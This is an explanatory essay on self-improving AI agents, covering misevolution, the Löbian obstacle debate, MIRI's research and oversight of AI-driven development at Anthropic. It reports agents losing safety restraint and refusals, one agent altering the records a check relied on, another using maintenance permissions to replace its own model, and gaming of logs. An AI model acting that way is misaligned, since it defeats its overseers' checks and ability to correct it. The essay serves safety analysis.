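An agent can become less safe even if its weights never change. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve through experience and called it *misevolution* when this process led to unintended or harmful behaviour. They found misevolution even in agents based on leading models of the time, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

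One observed risk was a decline in *safety alignment*, the model's trained tendency to avoid harmful behaviour, as the agent accumulated memories. Everitt and colleagues would not count learning from memories as self-modification, but an agent that writes its own notes and later follows them can change its behaviour as much as one that edits its code.

Suppose the parcel robot keeps notes on how its shifts went. On a busy day it skips the check for fragile parcels, finishes early and gets a good rating. It records that skipping the check saves time. If nothing breaks for the next few days, it collects more notes like this one and eventually stops checking. Each note may be accurate, but together they lead the robot to abandon a check that helps only on the rare occasion when a parcel would otherwise have broken.

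Shao and colleagues also found that agents introduced security vulnerabilities when they created and reused tools. A tool can be safe for its first task and dangerous for a later one. For example, an agent might write a program that deletes every file in a temporary folder, and later run it on a folder that contains someone's work. The agent may not intend any damage, and may be just as willing to refuse harmful requests as before.

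Evaluators can also make such losses more likely. Suppose the parcel robot sorts 40 parcels an hour and spends a tenth of its time checking for fragile ones. A version without the check would sort about 44. An evaluator that counts only sorted parcels will score that version higher, so a search for higher-scoring versions will tend to remove the check.

Designers can add the missing behaviour to the evaluation. For the robot, this might mean including enough fragile parcels in every test that carelessness significantly lowers its score. But the number of tests grows with the number of things a rewrite could damage, and designers have to think of those things in advance. Irregular reached a similar conclusion about retraining, because the full effects of changing the weights are hard to determine.

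### Are these changes of goals?

Most of the changes in these experiments affected the agents' skills. A better editing tool helps a coding agent do what it was already trying to do, as does a better way of finding improvements or a model with knowledge of kelp.

The hyperagent that began rejecting borderline papers is a less obvious case, because its instructions now contained a different standard for accepting a paper. But the new standard was a means of predicting the conferences' decisions, which was its task, and the evaluator still scored those predictions in the same way. The hyperagents also wrote new reward functions, but these specified goals for the simulated robot, not for the agents themselves.

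The refusal that disappeared in Irregular's experiment and the decline in safety alignment that Shao and colleagues found are mainly losses of restraint. An agent shows restraint when it declines to do something it could do, and it can lose that restraint without becoming more skilled or taking on a new task. The vulnerable tools fit this description less well, since an agent can write insecure code because it fails to notice the flaw.

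A model that loses its restraint may also have changed its goals. If it used to refuse a request because it was trying to prevent harm, it may no longer be trying to do so. If the refusal was closer to a habit, training could have removed the habit and left the model's other aims intact. Both explanations predict that the model will now comply with the original request. Researchers could try to distinguish them by giving the model a harmless task that it could complete in several ways, some of which would hurt other people, and comparing its choices before and after the change.

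Behaviour alone may not show whether an agent's goals have changed, because every policy is optimal for some utility function. One can therefore describe any change in behaviour as a change of goals by choosing a suitable function afterwards. This description is useful only if it also predicts what the agent will do in new situations.

None of these experiments clearly shows an agent replacing its own goal. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents experiments, the agents could not rewrite the evaluator's scoring rule because the researchers gave them no access to the evaluator. We therefore cannot infer from these results whether an agent with that access would change the scoring rule.

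Some newer systems come closer to changing goals directly. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an AI agent that works inside another network's training run. When the agent finds something the network is failing to learn, it can change the training data, architecture, weight-update rule or training objective. The objective is the function that training optimizes, so changing it can alter what the finished network tends to do. doubleAI's agent is separate from the network it changes, and its purpose is to help that network learn. If an agent could choose the objective for training its own successor, it would partly control both the utility function and the approval procedure.

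## Do the self-reference problems matter for real systems?

None of the agents in these experiments had to prove anything about its successor. Since at least 2013, researchers have disagreed about whether the Löbian obstacle and the related paradoxes matter for AI systems that learn from data and approve changes by testing them. The question has become more urgent as AI companies use their models to build the next ones. Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that researchers still lack clear frameworks for thinking about where this process is likely to lead.

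### The case that they matter

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expect similar difficulties outside formal logic. They trace the problem to self-reference, which also limits what programs can work out about other programs. An agent that reasons about its successors needs a rule for how far to trust their conclusions. With too much trust, it may approve terrible changes, and with too little, it will reject obviously good ones. Their main evidence is that the procrastination paradox recurred in a system that used probabilities instead of proofs.

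No computer could run that system, though, and it had access to its own probabilities with arbitrarily small error. Today's learning systems have no such access, so the result does not show that they would procrastinate for the same reason.

Defenders of this research also argue that even a tiny independent risk in each rewrite adds up over a billion rewrites. In an online debate about MIRI's work, one defender imagined a computer emulation of a human brain that tries to become superintelligent through a billion mostly small changes while keeping its values. The defender argued that if the emulation checked the changes by careful human reasoning, it would probably end up with different values or stop working, unless it realised how much confidence each change required and made far fewer of them. The defender knew of no method except formal proof that could give enough confidence for most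 of the changes.

The critic in that debate replied that people predict their own and each other's behaviour fairly reliably without proofs, so an AI might use some similar kind of reasoning that Löb's theorem does not affect. The defender thought this possible but did not expect AI developers to find a safe version by accident. The argument from a billion rewrites is strong if nobody can correct the system, but much weaker if people can restore earlier versions.

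Demski argues that a safety property can last only if the system has self-trust. If an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers have to make sure it never gets the chance, which puts them in a permanent contest with it. They should therefore want constraints that the system would choose to keep, even if they do not plan to let it modify itself. This argument does not depend on formal proof or a large number of rewrites.

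This seems to be the best argument for the research, but it supports the general question more than the work on Löb's theorem. Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach and thinks that theorems about probabilistic agents can be strong enough. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than have an agent prove that each action is safe. The tiling theorems published in 2025 follow this approach, but Demski expects such results to need much more work before they give developers advice that isn't already obvious.

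### Why not require a proof for each change?

The critic in the online debate, who had worked on using mathematics to check what software will do (program verification), pointed out that an AI can choose changes that are easy to verify. Suppose the parcel robot sorts all possible situations into three categories: the parcel is on the belt, in the gripper or on the floor. It then lists every move between categories that a new routine might allow. If none of those moves leads to the floor, the routine will never drop a parcel. The check always finishes because there are finitely many categories, and engineers have used similar methods successfully on complex software.

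The critic added that designers could simply require a safety proof for each change. This would rule out safe changes that nobody can prove safe, but the critic did not consider that a serious restriction.

The defender replied that research on the Löbian obstacle *starts* from this proposal. The obstacle prevents an AI from trusting a successor just because the successor follows the rule. The AI could examine the successor's code in detail, but the successor might build a much more intelligent system, which would build another. The first AI cannot understand the millionth system's design, so it needs general grounds for trusting the reasoning of all the systems in between.

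Another participant described a robot arm that bakes cakes inside a box that also has a red button that would kill a puppy if pressed. A safety module vetoes any action with more than a negligible risk of pressing the button. The designers then let the robot rewrite its code, subject to the same veto. The participant asked whether the module would really reject a change from a slow sorting algorithm to a faster one.

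The safety module should be able to approve that change, because the two algorithms give the same results. Approving a new planner is harder, because the module would have to predict everything the planner might do or trust the planner's own reasoning that its plans are safe. Approving a new safety module is harder still. The critic is therefore right about a large class of software improvements, and the Löbian obstacle concerns changes to the parts of a system that make or approve decisions.

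People who believe that ZFC is sound can justify a successor that uses it, but a machine that reasons only within ZFC cannot. Schmidhuber's point that people also cannot justify unprovable improvements therefore doesn't help with the Löbian obstacle.

### Statistical learning and the finite universe

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) objects that AI became successful after researchers moved from logic to statistical learning, and that an agent that insists on logical certainty will be too inefficient to behave intelligently in the real world. Statistical learning has had far greater success since 2015, which strengthens the objection. It gives good reason to doubt that anyone will build a highly capable agent that proves every action is safe. A learning system could still use proofs for a few important decisions, such as whether to replace its own safety checks.

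Hibbard also argues that the certainty is an illusion. An agent's proofs about the world rely on assumed probabilities about what it will observe and whether its memory is reliable. For example, the parcel robot's proof that a new routine is worth installing is only as reliable as its estimate of how likely the routine is to jam. His argument applies less to proofs about code. The robot needs to assume little more than working hardware to rely on a proof that two sorting algorithms always give the same result.

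Hibbard's most ambitious argument is that the Löbian obstacle cannot arise in a finite universe. The universe can hold at most about 10¹²⁴ bits of information, so an agent needs only theories about finite sets. Every statement in such a theory can in principle be settled by checking all the cases. The theory cannot express the claim that no proof of *any* length leads to a contradiction, which is the subject of Gödel's second theorem. Hibbard looked for a counterpart to Gödel's theorems in such theories and did not find one.

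An agent can check all the cases only in principle. If a successor's proofs can be 1,000 symbols long and there are ten symbols, the agent would have to consider 10¹⁰⁰⁰ strings. Hibbard expects agents to use equations and procedures as shortcuts, and sees checking these shortcuts as no different from checking any other algorithm. But if the algorithm is a successor that reasons for itself, the agent again needs a general reason to trust conclusions it hasn't examined. The practical problem therefore remains in a finite universe, even though the theorem's assumptions no longer hold.

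### Keeping the top level fixed

Designers could avoid the problem by never letting the system change the part that approves changes. The parcel robot might rewrite its sorting routine and planner, but never the code that decides whether to install the new versions. In a learning system, the fixed part might be the learning algorithm, while the abilities it produces grow without a set limit. A supporter of this proposal suggested that it would be easier to argue that such a system will stay safe, because at least one part never changes.

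Most present systems have little or no control over the procedure that selects their modifications. In ordinary training, an algorithm chosen by people adjusts a model's weights, and the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot edit its evaluator. Because no agent has to approve a new approval procedure, the Löbian obstacle does not arise in its original form.

Demski replied that if designers do not understand what a learning algorithm has produced, they cannot rule out that it contains something that acts like an agent and has its own preferences about self-improvement. Knowing what the algorithm would produce after unlimited training does not help much, because any interesting system would take too long to reach that point. The supporter answered that a good enough guarantee would also show that these inner agents were too limited to improve themselves, but doubted that people could learn to train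 systems so reliably within two decades.

Experiments have already exposed a simpler weakness. One agent defeated a fixed check by changing the records that the check used, and another used its routine maintenance permissions to replace its own underlying model. Keeping a fixed top level is sensible, but it works only if that level includes everything the approval depends on, such as the test data, the logs and the power to deploy a new version. In many systems that appear to have a fixed top level, only part of it is fixed.

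### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy carried out an unusually thorough outside assessment of this kind of research in 2016. MIRI submitted five results it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy's technical advisers reviewed them, as did seven computer science professors and one graduate student. One of the advisers was Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic.

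The review concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its theoretical research had little potential to reduce risks from advanced AI compared with other work Open Philanthropy might fund. It compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are based on deep learning, so the scenario in which the advisers expected the research to be least useful has become more likely.

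The review is weaker evidence about the Löbian obstacle in particular, because four of the five results concerned logical uncertainty. The fifth, Fallenstein and Kumar's work on the HOL4 proof assistant, concerned systems that reason about themselves, and its reviewer found it technically impressive. Open Philanthropy also called its judgement of the research's potential tentative, partly because few people were clearly qualified to assess it. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics for longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

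Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but gave $500,000 instead. In 2017, it recommended another $3.75 million over three years. Both grants were for MIRI as a whole, so they do not show that Open Philanthropy had come to value the theory.

Daniel Dewey, who had spent about 100 hours studying MIRI's agenda for the review, later put the chance that MIRI's theoretical work would be very helpful at about 10 per cent. He knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an AI system had helped anyone fix or prevent a problem in a real one. He thought the most compelling defence of the work was that basic science often proves useful in unpredictable ways. That may be true of research on self-reference, but it gives little reason to prefer this research to other basic science about AI.

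### Comparing the theory with present systems

Whether a particular problem affects a system depends largely on whether the system demands proof, whether it can change its own approval procedure and whether it has to trust a successor it cannot predict:

| System | Demands proof? | Can change its approval procedure? | Must trust an unpredictable successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Yes | Yes, with a proof | Yes, for most new proof searchers |
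| Darwin Gödel Machine | No | No | Only until an outside program tests it |
| Coding agent in Irregular's experiment | No | In effect, because it could train, test and deploy a new model | Yes |
| A company using AI to develop AI | Rarely | Yes, through its staff | Yes, though staff can withdraw a model |

The strict Löbian obstacle applies only to an agent that demands proof and has to trust a successor's proofs, and none of these existing systems works that way. They accept a change if it scores well or seems sensible, so they can easily adopt a bad one. In practice, trusting a successor too much is a greater danger than trusting it too little, as an agent that relied on ZFC might do if it could not justify a good rewrite.

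Spurious proofs are also unlikely to affect these systems, since they do not choose actions by searching for proofs about what they will do. The procrastination paradox has a closer counterpart in practice, because a coding agent might leave a failing test for its next session to fix, and that session might do the same. Deadlines and limits on computing time usually end the delays, so the risk is greater for agents that run indefinitely. An agent could also postpone the work through carelessness, without any reasoning about its successors.

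The theory of changing goals applies most directly to present systems because it does not depend on proof. It will matter more as companies give agents more control over training.

### What cheap machine-checked proofs change

In 2026, AI systems began writing large numbers of mathematical proofs that computers can check. This weakens the old objection that searching for proofs takes too long. Unlike Schmidhuber's original searcher, a language model that has learned what useful proofs look like can often guess which techniques to try.

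Easy proofs also suit the suggester-verifier design, with a language model as the suggester. The parcel robot could accept a thousand faster routines this way, each with a proof that it gives the same output as the old routine. The remaining risk would come mainly from the axioms, the checker and the hardware.

Developers could use such proofs to protect the fixed parts of a system. For example, they might prove that an agent's code cannot alter the log of its tool calls or write to the server that stores its test results. Protecting the log would address the kind of gaming that Zhang and colleagues found in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

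Löb's theorem limits which proofs exist, so improving the proof searcher does not remove the limit.

Developers also need a formal statement of what they want to prove. "The new routine sorts every list correctly" is easy to state formally, but nobody has an equally precise definition of an honest answer or a harmless plan. For an AI assistant, the axioms about the environment would also have to cover its users and much of the outside world. A neural network's weights are exact numbers, so people can prove some narrow facts about them, but they cannot prove that new weights preserve a model's good intentions without first defining those intentions.

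A correct proof can also make it easy to miss that the statement it proves was badly chosen. Suppose the robot's designers want it never to drop a parcel, and they ask for a proof that the gripper never opens above the floor. Even if the proof is correct, a parcel could still slip out of the closed gripper. If an AI writes both the statement and the proof, someone has to check that the statement means what the designers intended. This is usually quicker than checking the proof, but it requires judgement, so a proof checker cannot do it.

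### How much AI development still passes through people?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, its model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review the work, and another copy of Claude checks each proposed change for faults before it goes in. In a test on past changes, Claude's review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on Anthropic's public website.

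People still set the goals and choose how to score the results, even when AI agents do much of the search for improvements. In one experiment, Claude-based agents investigated whether a weak model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

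Anthropic has since estimated that Claude leads 26 per cent of its AI research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task and people only supervise (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, September 2026). The share had been below 1 per cent in February, and Claude was not working fully autonomously on any of the tasks measured (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). The figures need some caution because Claude itself studied how people carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had automated them.

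The same report shows how little of the agents' activity a person examines. In August 2026, Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents and found that an automatic monitor had blocked about 1 in 47,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. People may see other parts of the work when they review code or results, so these numbers do not measure all human oversight. But they show that human approval of AI development no longer means a person approves each step.

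Human review also limits how fast the work can go, and according to The Decoder, it is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Suppose a change used to take eight hours to write and two hours to review. If AI cut the writing time to zero and review time stayed the same, the work would go five times faster. To go faster still, the company would have to review less or let AI do more of the reviewing. Machine-checked proofs could safely replace some human review for changes with a clear formal specification, but a change to a model's training data or objective rarely has one.

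Using AI to review AI is less reliable if both make the same mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of an AI's changes contain a serious error and a reviewer catches 90 per cent of these errors. One change in 1,000 will then get through with a serious error. If half the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares and therefore never catches, and it still catches 90 per cent of the rest, the rate rises to about 1 in 180. This is a practical version of the difficulty raised by Löb's theorem, although it does not involve the theorem, because a system's approval of its own reasoning adds little reassurance if that reasoning is at fault.

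Outside evaluators have had some access to this process. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

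Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to. If Koch's boundary includes both Anthropic's staff and its models, the whole organisation is improving itself with growing help from AI. If it includes only a model, people still decide much of what its successor will be. The theory of self-modifying agents fits the second case better, but current AI development is closer to the first.

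The balance could shift quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.
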